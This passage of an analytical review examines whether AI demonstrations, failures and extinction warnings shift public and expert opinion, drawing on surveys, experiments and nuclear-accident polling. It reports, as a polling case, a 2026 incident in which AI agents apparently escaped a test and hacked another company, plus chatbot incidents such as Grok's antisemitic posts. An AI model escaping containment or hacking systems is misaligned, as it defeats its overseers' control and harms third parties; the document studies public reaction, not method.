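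The study also found differences by culture, which it measured crudely by giving each user their country's score on traits such as individualism. Users from more individualistic countries joined earlier and were more negative. Those from countries where people are less comfortable with uncertainty were less likely to be positive, but they did not join later. How much a country accepts hierarchy made no detectable difference.

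The discussion became more critical over those two months. Rauchfleisch and colleagues attribute this mainly to more sceptical people joining, not to early enthusiasts changing their minds. Their evidence is that users who joined later were less positive on average. This shows that newcomers contributed to the change, but not that early users' opinions stayed the same, because the analysis used a single average for each user over the whole period. Users also averaged only about 2.4 tweets each, so the typical user posted too little to reveal a change of mind.

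### A year of Dutch news and Dutch opinion

To find out whether news coverage changes minds, researchers need to know what people read and survey the same people repeatedly. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, came close to doing this in the Netherlands. They expected a "moral panic", in which news reports and public opinion would both become more negative about ChatGPT. They collected 2,056 articles that mentioned ChatGPT from January to October 2023 and linked them to a panel survey in which people answered questions about ChatGPT four times during the same months.

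| Survey period (2023) | Respondents | Had heard of ChatGPT | Effect on society (1 = worse, 7 = better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January/February | 1,212 | 56% | 3.58 |
| March/April | 1,083 | 73% | 3.32 |
| July/August | 910 | 84% | 3.54 |
| September/October | 750 | 88% | 3.59 |

Dubèl and colleagues estimated each person's exposure to news about ChatGPT from how often they normally used each newspaper or news site and how many articles about ChatGPT it had published in the four weeks before each survey. Among people who had not heard of ChatGPT by the previous survey, their model predicted that 45% of those with low exposure (one standard deviation below the mean) would have heard of it by the next survey, compared with 54% of those with high exposure (one standard deviation above). The model adjusted for age, education, attitude to technology and several other characteristics. Heavy news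 readers may still have had other ways of hearing about ChatGPT, such as better-informed friends, so the news itself may account for only part of the nine-point difference.

Exposure to the coverage had no detectable effect on opinion. People who read outlets with more negative coverage did not come to expect AI to have worse effects on society, and people who read more strongly worded coverage did not come to expect larger effects. The estimates are precise enough to make a strong effect unlikely. A person with one standard deviation more exposure to positive coverage gave answers about 0.04 standard deviations more positive, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.02 to 0.10.

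A weaker effect could still exist, because the measure of exposure was rough. Someone who reads a newspaper every day may skip every article about AI, and Dubèl and colleagues did not analyse what people saw on television or social media. The overall tone of Dutch coverage of ChatGPT also stayed stable during the year, and the share of negative sentences fell slightly. Dubèl and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test whether the media can drive a panic, because no panic occurred.

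In their model, people's views of ChatGPT's effect on society grew slightly more positive over time. But the raw average in the autumn was almost exactly the same as in January and February. The model shows a rise because it predicts each answer from the same person's previous answer, so the first answers it could predict were from March and April, when the average was lowest.

That low point came around the time GPT-4 and the open letter calling for a pause appeared, in March 2023. Only people who had heard of ChatGPT answered the question, and about 180 of those who answered in March and April had only just heard of it, so these newcomers could explain part of the dip. But to produce the whole dip while everyone else's opinion stayed the same, they would have had to average about 2.4 on the seven-point scale, which seems too low. Some people probably became more negative that spring and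 recovered by the summer. Downs's cycle would predict such a brief reaction, but the surveys were too far apart to link it to a particular event.

Dropout also limits what the Dutch study can show. By the autumn, 38% of the people in its first ChatGPT survey had dropped out. Those who remained were similar in age and education to the original group, but they may have differed in attitude. If people who disliked ChatGPT were more likely to leave, the later averages would be too positive.

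The study also didn't measure opinion before the launch. When respondents were first asked about ChatGPT, more than half had already heard of it, and many had presumably formed a first impression. If early news stories shaped that impression, the study would have missed that effect. And because its questions were about ChatGPT's effect on society, it can't show whether the news made anyone more worried about extinction.

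### What happens when people read a warning?

In an experiment, researchers don't have to guess what people have read. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. One group saw five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups saw headlines about either present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, and a control group saw none.

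The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the increase was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one participant in four raising their rating by one point. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the increase was 0.31 points and no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The effect seems real but small.

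Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI is already causing, as some critics argue. They found no consistent evidence that it does. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of significance after correction. In the larger third experiment, people who had read about extinction rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Judging by the reported p-value, the third experiment makes a drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely.

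In every group, participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, and that AI was more capable of causing them. They expected both kinds to be about equally serious if they happened. These ratings measure what people believe about the harms rather than how worried they are, although the University of Zurich reported them under the headline *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

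The experiments also can't show whether talk of extinction distracts governments or funders, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out in a review of the research. Unlike survey respondents, a minister with one AI bill to write or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between priorities.

Longer texts may have more effect than short ones. In a 2021 experiment, Bingaman and colleagues showed some people a single sentence about AI's promise or its dangers. Support for developing AI was 58% with no sentence, 59% after the promising one and 55% after the threatening one, which mentioned the end of humanity. In May 2024, other researchers gave Americans mock news articles of about 400 words, which described either the benefits or the risks of AI across the same topics, including jobs, health care and education. They concluded that the articles strongly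 influenced beliefs about AI and support for developing it. People ordinarily see both kinds of article, however, so the effects may largely cancel out.

### An evening at Harvard

A live argument might persuade people more than a headline. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book co-written with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put common objections to Soares for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded.

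Among the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares could match, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) gave the same answer both times, while 33% raised their estimate and 7% lowered it. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change. People chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range (40–60%) to the middle of the next (60–80%).

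The audience was not typical. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey that used the same sentence. People who attend a talk with that title are probably already interested in the danger. Only about half of the roughly 180 people present provided answers that Kestin and Soares could match. Some may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. Since both authors took part in the event, it would be good for someone else to repeat the study.

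The people who said they had known least about the subject changed their estimates most. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them, and the average increase was 12 percentage points. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. This is what one would expect if the talk's arguments were new to some people and familiar to others. But the survey asked about prior knowledge only after the talk. People who were surprised by the talk might have concluded that they hadn't known much before, which could explain part of the pattern.

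Like the headline experiments, the Harvard survey shows that people can change their estimates of AI risk within an hour or so. It had no follow-up, so it can't show whether they would still give the higher estimate a month later.

### Do extinction warnings lead people to act?

Even if warnings change beliefs, they may not get people to sign a petition or contact a politician. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a November 2025 paper, Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation and three colleagues argued that extinction is the wrong subject for a public campaign. They gave three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death, so they may reject messages that contain them. They underestimate exponential growth, so scenarios of accelerating AI progress feel unrealistic. And they pay more attention to things they can relate to their own lives, which is hard to do with an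 unprecedented catastrophe.

Their main new evidence was a test of 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, each person saw four messages and chose the ones that would make them most and least likely to act. Of the six themes, jobs did best, followed by children. Existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The sample was large enough to make the ranking fairly reliable, but a ranking doesn't show how strongly each message motivated people. The extinction messages would still have ranked last if all 18 messages had been strongly motivating and the extinction ones only slightly less so. Each theme also had only three messages, so one badly chosen message could lower the whole theme's score. This happened to mental health, whose average fell largely because of a single message about an AI therapist.

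Trippenbach and colleagues also used Google search data. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the extinction statement came out in May 2023 but remained rare, and searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero. Both rose in August 2025, when the suicide of a teenager who had used a chatbot was in the news. The chart probably understates the earlier interest, because Google shows searches relative to the chart's highest point. Trippenbach and colleagues describe search data as a limited measure of how important an issue is to the public.

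The experiments fit poorly with the first psychological reason, that people reject messages about their own death. If they did, the extinction headlines should have had no effect or made people more dismissive, but Hoes and Gilardi found that the headlines raised people's ratings of the danger. At Harvard, none of the people who knew little about the subject lowered their estimates. The paper acknowledges that nobody has directly tested its psychological explanations on messages about AI.

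Recent polls also count against part of the argument. The paper found no strong evidence that public concern about extinction was growing. But YouGov's measure had begun to rise from its 2024 low months before the paper appeared, and by April 2026 it was almost back to its 2023 level. After that summer's agent escapes, the Existential Risk Observatory also found more Americans naming AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction. These polls show that many people can take the idea seriously. Warnings may have contributed to the rise in concern, but so may the behaviour of the AI systems.

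None of these polls shows that worried people are ready to act. In a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, which Trippenbach and colleagues also used, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. The paper's claim that extinction warnings have not produced a mass movement is therefore more convincing than its explanation of why they haven't.

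It's also unclear whether the alternative would work better. Jobs came first in the message test, but people in the Seismic Foundation's focus groups rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about harm to children or workers will lead to safety tests, independent audits and liability rules that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They concede that governments might instead stop at measures such as age limits for chatbots.

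To settle the dispute, researchers would need to measure what people do. Hoes and Gilardi included signing a petition for responsible AI development among their outcomes, but their article covers only the effects on beliefs. A better test would randomly assign people to receive a warning about extinction, a warning about jobs or no warning, then count how many in each group contacted a politician in the following weeks.

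## Do AI failures worry people more than AI feats?

Polls have not shown that AI failures worry people more than AI feats do. Research on other technologies gives good reasons to expect this, and nuclear plant accidents have sometimes changed public opinion a great deal. But pollsters have rarely asked the same question shortly before and after an AI failure. The few polls that came close to doing this found little change in general attitudes to AI after either a failure or a feat.

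### Accidents as signals

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that the number of people an accident kills is a poor guide to how strongly the public will react. A train crash can kill dozens without putting many others off trains, because most people know roughly why trains crash and how often. A much smaller accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause lasting alarm if people take it as a sign that a worse one is coming. Slovic called this the accident's signal potential. It would explain why Three Mile Island did lasting damage to the nuclear industry.

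Slovic and his colleagues had asked people to rate 81 hazards on many characteristics, and found that the ratings varied mainly along two dimensions. One was dread, which is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and unfair in whom they harm. The other was how unknown a hazard is, which is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to show their effects and poorly understood by science. Accidents involving hazards that were high on both dimensions had the most signal potential.

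Advanced AI is probably high on both too. It is new, its developers can't fully explain how it works, and some experts think it could kill everyone. If it is high on both, even a minor AI failure should worry people far more than the harm it did would justify. But a feat can also be a signal. AlphaGo hurt nobody, yet someone who saw it win could reasonably have concluded that machines would soon surpass people at other things. So signal potential alone doesn't imply that failures worry people more than feats do.

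Slovic argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that trust is easier to destroy than to create, which is a reason to expect AI failures to affect concern more than feats do. He had asked 103 students how much each of 45 invented news items about a nearby nuclear plant would raise or lower their trust in its managers, and bad news generally had a larger effect than good news. In a 2004 study of British views of genetically modified food, however, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon found that this asymmetry depended partly on what people already believed.

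These results apply only loosely to AI. A clean inspection of a nuclear plant is good news about safety, but an AI feat may be good news about medicine and bad news about jobs without showing whether the developers are careful.

### What three reactor accidents did to opinion

In CBS News polls, 69% of Americans approved of building more nuclear power plants in 1977. Approval was 46% just after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and 34% just after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. It had recovered to 57% by 2008, but was 43% in the days after the Fukushima disaster of March 2011.

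The accidents may not have caused all of these large drops. The readings before and after Three Mile Island are about two years apart, and other polls suggest that support had begun to slip before the accident. The 1979 and 1986 readings are seven years apart. In a 1994 review of three decades of American polls, Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap found that opponents of new plants became the majority in the early 1980s, so Chernobyl added to an existing trend.

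Gallup had a much closer baseline for Fukushima. In the week before the accident, 57% of Americans favoured nuclear energy, and the figure was the same a year later. Gallup asked about using nuclear energy rather than building more plants, so its results don't show that the drop in the CBS poll had reversed. They do suggest that a disaster across the Pacific had little lasting effect on how Americans felt about nuclear power in general.

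In Japan the effect lasted much longer. The accident forced more than 100,000 people from their homes. In the *Asahi Shimbun* newspaper's polls, supporters of restarting the country's reactors did not outnumber opponents until February 2023, almost 12 years later. By then energy prices had risen sharply after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which may be why opinion changed.

A serious failure can therefore change opinion by ten points or more. The change can last for years among the people it harmed or nearly harmed, but may disappear within a year among other people. Most people have seen every AI incident so far from a distance, as Americans saw the Fukushima accident.

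### Five chatbot incidents

Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist and antisemitic messages. None of the long-running American poll series had started by then. In Britain, YouGov asked people about AlphaGo's victory five days before Tay's launch, but it doesn't seem to have repeated the question soon afterwards. In YouGov's British tracker, the share naming AI as a likely cause of extinction barely changed between 2016 and early 2022, so any lasting effect on that particular worry was probably small. Any effect in the spring of 2016 went unmeasured, and would be hard to separate from that of AlphaGo's match, which had ended eight days before Tay's launch.

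Tay may also have had little signal potential because its failure had a familiar explanation. People could blame the users who taught it to swear at minorities and conclude that Microsoft should have anticipated this.

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Google rejected the claim and most AI researchers disagreed with it. The episode is hard to class as a failure, since LaMDA was holding a fluent conversation, as Google had designed it to do. Pew Research Center surveys from before and after the episode, in November 2021 and December 2022, found almost the same level of concern about AI. A lasting jump in general concern is therefore unlikely, although Pew changed the wording between the two surveys and they could have missed a brief reaction. Pew's question was also too general to show whether more people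 had begun to worry about machine consciousness.

None of the polls taken before and after the Bing chatbot's threats and declarations of love in February 2023 can measure the incident's effect separately. The period when Pew's measure rose most includes the incident, but also GPT-4, the open letter and the extinction statement. The Dutch panel studied by Dubèl and colleagues covers a narrower period. Its members' view of ChatGPT's effect on society worsened that spring and had recovered by the summer. Bing might have contributed to that dip, but so might GPT-4, and the question was about a different company's chatbot.

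Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic messages on 8 July 2025. Polls were taken much closer to this incident than to the other four. In YouGov's polls, 47% of Americans said in late June that AI would have a negative effect on society, and 45% said so in August. If the August sample resembled June's, that is a fall of 2 points, give or take about 5.5, so the posts could have made a few per cent of Americans more pessimistic without the polls detecting it. A larger effect that lasted until August is unlikely. Civiqs' daily tracking from that summer could show whether opinion shifted briefly after the posts.

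As with Tay, people could explain the failure without supposing that a machine had escaped control. xAI blamed a change it had made to the system, and many critics blamed Musk's wish for a less "politically correct" chatbot. Someone who accepted either explanation would have learned more about the company than about AI.

In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son. Hers was the first lawsuit against the company to draw wide attention, and other families sued later. Pew's measure of general concern was almost the same in August 2024 and June 2025, so the early lawsuits had no visible effect on it.

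But a question about AI in daily life is probably the wrong one for this kind of harm, because a parent who reads about the lawsuits might become very worried about chatbots and children without changing their answer. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of June and July 2026, 61% of Americans expected AI to have a negative impact on children's safety online over the next ten years, while 11% expected a positive one. Of the six areas in that survey, only privacy and data security did worse. The centre had not asked about children in the previous wave, so its results can't show whether the lawsuits raised this worry or it already existed.

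### A feat: Claude Mythos

The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 is a better test because Annenberg surveyed a probability sample of Americans before it and followed up afterwards. The first wave ran from 17 February to 20 March with 1,330 people, and 1,241 of them also took part in the second, from 16 June to 19 July. This is one of the few panel surveys conducted both before and after an AI demonstration.

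The share who expected AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years to be negative went from 41.9% to 39.5%, a change of −2.4 points between the two full samples (95% interval −7.2 to +2.4). Comparing the 1,241 panel members' answers with their own earlier ones gives a change of −1.4 points (95% interval −5.1 to +2.3). If pessimism rose at all by the summer, it probably rose by no more than about two and a half points, well below the rise Pew measured in 2023.

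A small or short-lived effect is still possible. The second wave began ten weeks after the announcement, so it would have missed a burst of worry that had passed by June. Mythos could also have raised pessimism by a few points while something else lowered it. And people who changed their minds in opposite directions cancel out in the total. The correlation between panel members' answers in the two waves was 0.64, so a fair number of people gave a different answer the second time, though some of that is noise from asking the same question twice.

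People didn't report hearing more about AI either. In the first wave, 78% had heard at least a moderate amount, compared with 76% in the second. Annenberg didn't ask about Mythos by name, so some respondents may have read a lot about the model, but its announcement doesn't seem to have made the public as a whole more aware of AI by the summer.

Mythos may have made people want more AI regulation. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65.4% to 67.9%, but the change was not statistically significant (interval −2.1 to +7.2 points). Among the panel members the rise was 3.4 points, and the interval barely includes zero (−0.3 to +7.1). A rise would be compatible with the flat result on AI's impact, because people can want stricter rules without expecting AI to turn out badly. Even if the rise is real, four months of other AI news could explain it.

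Opposition to building new data centres in the respondent's own area did change a lot. It rose from 48.9% to 60.6%, an increase of 11.8 points before rounding (interval +6.9 to +16.6). The increase was 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, and the share of all respondents who were strongly opposed rose from 31% to 44%. This shows that the panel could detect a large change of opinion within four months, which matters for interpreting the other results.

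Mythos probably didn't cause much of the rise in opposition to data centres. The Annenberg Public Policy Center linked the opposition in its survey's first wave to communities' concerns about energy costs and local impact, and those arguments grew during 2026. However, opposing a data centre is one of the few things an ordinary person can do about AI, so the survey can't rule out that general unease about the technology shows up there first.

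Annenberg also didn't ask about the risks that Mythos was most likely to make people worry about, such as extinction, loss of control over AI, and AI systems that hack computers, even though Anthropic had withheld the model because of its skill at finding security weaknesses. The closest item was AI's impact on personal privacy and data security, which 69% expected to be negative in the summer. But the centre asked about seven of its 13 areas of life only in the first wave and the other six, including this one, only in the second, so none of the 13 can be compared before and after the announcement.

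Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of people who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. According to Roser, Gallup interviewed 3,270 people for the latest survey on 4–11 May, about a month after the Mythos announcement. The rise and its timing could easily give the impression that Mythos had alarmed people.

But the Quinnipiac University Poll had already found a similar change by March 2026, two weeks before the announcement. Since April 2025, the share of people who expected AI to do harm in daily life had risen 11 points, and the share who expected it to reduce job opportunities had risen from 56% to 70%. Gallup's rise probably began before anyone outside a small circle had an opinion about Mythos. It was also largest among adults under 30, who had become much more likely to expect AI to cut jobs. A model's skill at finding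 security weaknesses does not obviously explain that shift.

### A failure: the agent escape

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and hacked another company. By Slovic's reasoning, this should have had much more signal potential than any of the chatbot incidents. The direct harm was small, but most people did not understand how it could happen, and it was easy to imagine a worse version.

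The poll that seems to show an effect came two months later. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported that 39% of Americans in an Ipsos poll ending on 20 September said AI was having a negative impact on society. That was up from 36% a month earlier and the highest share since Ipsos began asking the question in March. The article also mentioned the agent escape as background, and a reader might well connect the escape with the increase.

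The three-point rise is too small to show that anything changed. The September poll covered 1,277 adults and had a margin of error of 3 points. The August figure probably comes from a survey of 1,215 adults on 21–24 August, for which Ipsos (2026) gives a margin of 2.9 points. The margin for the difference is therefore

√(3² + 2.9²) ≈ 4.2

so the change was somewhere between a fall of about one point and a rise of about seven. If opinion had not changed at all, two polls of this size would still differ by three points or more about one time in six.

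"Highest since March" is weaker evidence of a change in opinion than it seems. Even if opinion were flat, the latest of six readings, for example, would have a one-in-six chance of being the highest.

A more basic problem is that both polls came after OpenAI disclosed the escape in July. If the news had made people more pessimistic straight away, the August figure would already have included the effect, and the comparison with September would miss it. The escape could explain the rise between August and September only if the news took more than a month to change people's views, or if it changed them through some later event.

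Later, in early September, a researcher left Anthropic over concern that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence, and Evan Hubinger, a scientist still there, put the chance of such an event within a decade at more than 10%. Major AI companies called for slower development and more oversight. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news about those calls. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) also reported that data centres were a prominent issue in major races before the November elections, and that President Donald Trump opposed slowing AI down because of competition from China.

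The escape may have caused some of this indirectly. It may have made company leaders more willing to ask for a slowdown, and their request may then have worried the public, much as GPT-4 may have raised concern through the open letter of 2023. But a poll can't show whether that happened, and people who hear a company's own leaders ask for a slowdown may be reacting mainly to who is asking.

### High numbers with nothing to compare them to

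Several other polls that autumn found widespread concern about AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) described a poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. In that poll, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

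These are good measures of what people thought in September, but they provide little evidence of how the escape changed opinion, because neither pollster published results for the same question from before July. Many Americans might have given the same answers in the spring. When Annenberg asked in February and March, two-thirds already thought the government was doing too little about AI.

ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) hints that the events of 2026 affected which dangers people had in mind. In a poll on 9–13 October, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 65% for many jobs disappearing and 33% for human extinction. In most earlier surveys, people worried a great deal about jobs but seldom had the chance to mention hacking. Hacking may have come first because both of the year's most famous AI events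 involved it. But again there is no earlier reading to compare with, and people worried about hackers long before they worried about AI.

The escape also didn't seem to convince people that autonomous AI was the main danger. When the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans in September which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Quinnipiac did not publish an earlier result for its question about threats to human survival either.

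### Questions from before and after the summer

The best evidence on the escape's effect is the one question that Quinnipiac's September survey repeated from March. The share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September, while the share who expected more good than harm was 34% both times. Quinnipiac called these results little changed. It interviewed people by random telephone calls in March, so the comparison avoids the problems of opt-in panels.

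The share of Americans who expect harm from AI in their own lives fell by 2 points between the March and September surveys. The March survey covered 1,397 adults. If September's was about as large, the margin of error on that change is 3.7 points before weighting and perhaps 5 after it, so the share could have risen by three points at most. Mythos, the agent escape, the resignation and the companies' calls for a slowdown all happened between the two surveys, but together they did not make Americans noticeably more likely to expect such harm.

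The table puts this next to the other questions that pollsters repeated.

| Question | Earlier | Later | Events in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg: AI's impact on the US will be negative | 41.9% (Feb–Mar 2026) | 39.5% (June–July 2026) | Mythos |
| Quinnipiac: more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | Mythos, the escape, the calls for a slowdown |
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) | The calls for a slowdown |
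| Rutgers: angry about AI | 19% (late 2024) | 30% (August 2026) | Mythos, the escape and much else |
| Existential Risk Observatory: names AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction | 24% (December 2025) | 34% (after the escapes) | Mythos, the escape and possibly the calls for a slowdown |

Two of the five questions show large rises, and neither is about AI's overall effect. The first comes from Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, in which half of Americans called themselves worried about AI in August 2026. The share who were angry had risen by 11 points since late 2024. The escape can't explain much of that rise, because the period is long and only a few weeks of it came after the disclosure.

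Anger is still worth measuring separately, because a failure may make people angry at a company without making them more afraid of the technology. Polls after the escape found widespread distrust. In the Reuters/Ipsos survey, 73% thought AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and in Quinnipiac's, 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. If failures mainly reduce trust, as Slovic's experiment with the students suggests, a question about harm in daily life would miss most of their effect. To tell whether the escape reduced trust, pollsters would need to have asked about it before July.

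The ten-point rise in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys is the best evidence that the year's events affected how people think about extinction. More people now think of AI when asked what could end humanity, and stories about agents breaking out of a test are a plausible reason. But the question mainly measures attention, and the samples are weak. The two surveys were also more than half a year apart, so they can't separate the effect of Mythos from that of the escape.

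### Did the failure do more than the feat?

Subtracting the Annenberg change, which covers only Mythos, from the Quinnipiac change, which covers both events, gives a crude estimate of the effect of the escape alone. The estimate is about zero, plus or minus at least six points, and the real uncertainty is larger because the two polls used different questions. The polls show no sign that the failure worried people more than the feat did, but they could not have detected a modest difference.

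It's less surprising that no drop in support like the one after Three Mile Island has appeared. In 1977 most Americans approved of building more nuclear plants, so an accident could change many people's minds. By the time of the agent escape, more than half of Americans were already more concerned than excited about AI. The news may have confirmed their view, and a survey question with fixed answers wouldn't show that they had become more certain of it.

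The harm was also remote from most people's lives. The victim of the escape was a company most people had never heard of, and nobody had to leave their home or throw away contaminated food. The American reaction to Fukushima suggests that even a disaster shown on television for weeks may not change general attitudes a year later if it happens to someone else. An AI failure that cut off a city's electricity or emptied people's bank accounts would be a much better test of Slovic's idea than any AI failure so far.

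The nuclear polls were also about something more concrete, since CBS asked whether to build more plants, while most AI pollsters ask what AI will do to society or daily life. The closest AI equivalent is Annenberg's question about local data centres, and opposition to those rose by almost 12 points in four months without any accident. The nuclear figures may therefore not measure fear alone, because people who oppose a new plant may be thinking about their electricity bills as well as a meltdown.

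The events of 2026 do not allow a clean comparison between a feat and a failure. By holding Mythos back, Anthropic presented it partly as a danger, so a reader could have taken the announcement as a warning even though nothing had gone wrong. The agent escape was a failure of containment, but it also showed that AI agents could break into a real company's systems, which is a kind of feat. The two stories should worry people about equally if they react mainly to what an AI system can do, but the escape should worry them more if they react mainly to whether anyone is in control of the system.

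An experiment could separate these two reactions better than another poll could. Researchers could give two groups of people an article about an AI system that breaks into a company's computers. One group would read that the company had hired the developers to test its defences, and the other that the system acted without anyone's permission. The system's ability would be the same in both versions, so any difference in worry would come from the loss of control.

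## Do experts change their forecasts and risk estimates after a demonstration?

Experts have changed their forecasts after AI demonstrations, but they haven't necessarily become more worried. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, machine-learning researchers' forecast of when AI would outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier. Their median estimate of the risk of human extinction stayed the same.

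Years before ChatGPT, a well-known essay argued that no demonstration would get experts to agree that dangerous AI was near. We can partly test that argument against later events.

### Yudkowsky: there will be no fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. They asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time. When three students sat together, five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. People tried to look calm, and each took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong.

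Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm lets people leave a building without looking foolish, even though most alarms are false, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it.

At the time, many AI researchers thought it was too early to work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Yudkowsky pointed out that this amounts to waiting for a sign that AGI is near, and gave several reasons not to wait. One was that a distant danger can still need early preparation. He borrowed Stuart Russell's example that if astronomers saw aliens on course to land in thirty years, people would start preparing at once.

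He also doubted that researchers would notice when AGI was close. In 1901 Wilbur Wright said powered flight was fifty years away, two years before helping to build the first aeroplane. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. Most researchers know less than the leading team does, so they are even less likely to see a breakthrough coming. They also tend to judge how far away AGI is by how hard their work feels with today's tools, although better tools soon make the same work easy.

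Yudkowsky suspected that forecasts of a distant AGI were not based on any model of progress. At a conference where most panellists agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two panellists gave tentative answers. One named a high score on a test of language understanding. Within months, AI scores on that test rose sharply, though not to the level the panellist had ruled out.

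Yudkowsky argued that whenever AI does something impressive, people can conclude that the task was easier than it looked. He thought this was mostly the right lesson from Deep Blue's victory at chess. AlphaGo seemed more significant to him because it used fairly general methods, but he did not claim to know whether a win at Go meant that AGI was ten years away, and he thought nobody else knew either.

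Yudkowsky predicted that no event short of AGI itself would bring experts to agree that AGI was near. After each breakthrough, they still would not know how many more were needed. One reader compared this to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, the expected number of further rolls is 20. Yudkowsky also expected prominent researchers to keep dismissing fears of extinction until very late.

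### Grace: concern builds up without one

Katja Grace (2021), of the research project AI Impacts, agreed in *Beyond fire alarms* that fear of looking scared makes people less cautious, but doubted that alarms cure it. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the participant who sat among actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was also ringing. Grace thought real fire alarms mostly help by waking people or alerting those who have not noticed the fire. She thought they also give nervous people an excuse to leave other than their own fear, and that in schools and dormitories people know someone in authority will be angry if they stay inside.

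Societies have also responded to many dangers without sudden agreement. A few scientists suspected that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, others investigated, and national bans followed a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences. A handful of researchers first worried about recombinant DNA, and their concern spread despite opposition until scientists held a conference on it at Asilomar. In Grace's model, embarrassment slows this process but does not stop it, because each new piece of evidence and each person who speaks up makes it slightly easier for the next person to speak up.

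On this view, an event matters partly because it changes what people can say without embarrassment. Grace suggested that Stephen Hawking's warning about AI was more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo was, because a respected person had taken responsibility for judging the danger.

Neither Grace nor Yudkowsky expected one demonstration to end disagreement among experts, so continued disagreement after ChatGPT would fit both accounts. A steady rise in experts' concern over many years would favour Grace's account. If experts had suddenly come to agree after a single event, Yudkowsky would have been wrong.

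AI has since passed milestones that might have served as alarms. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* distinguishes an alarm from a warning shot, such as an AI trying to break out of a lab. Its example of an alarm is an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, provided people already widely agreed that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025, but there had been no such agreement beforehand. There had also been none before AI beat the best human players at chess and Go.

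### What machine-learning researchers forecast

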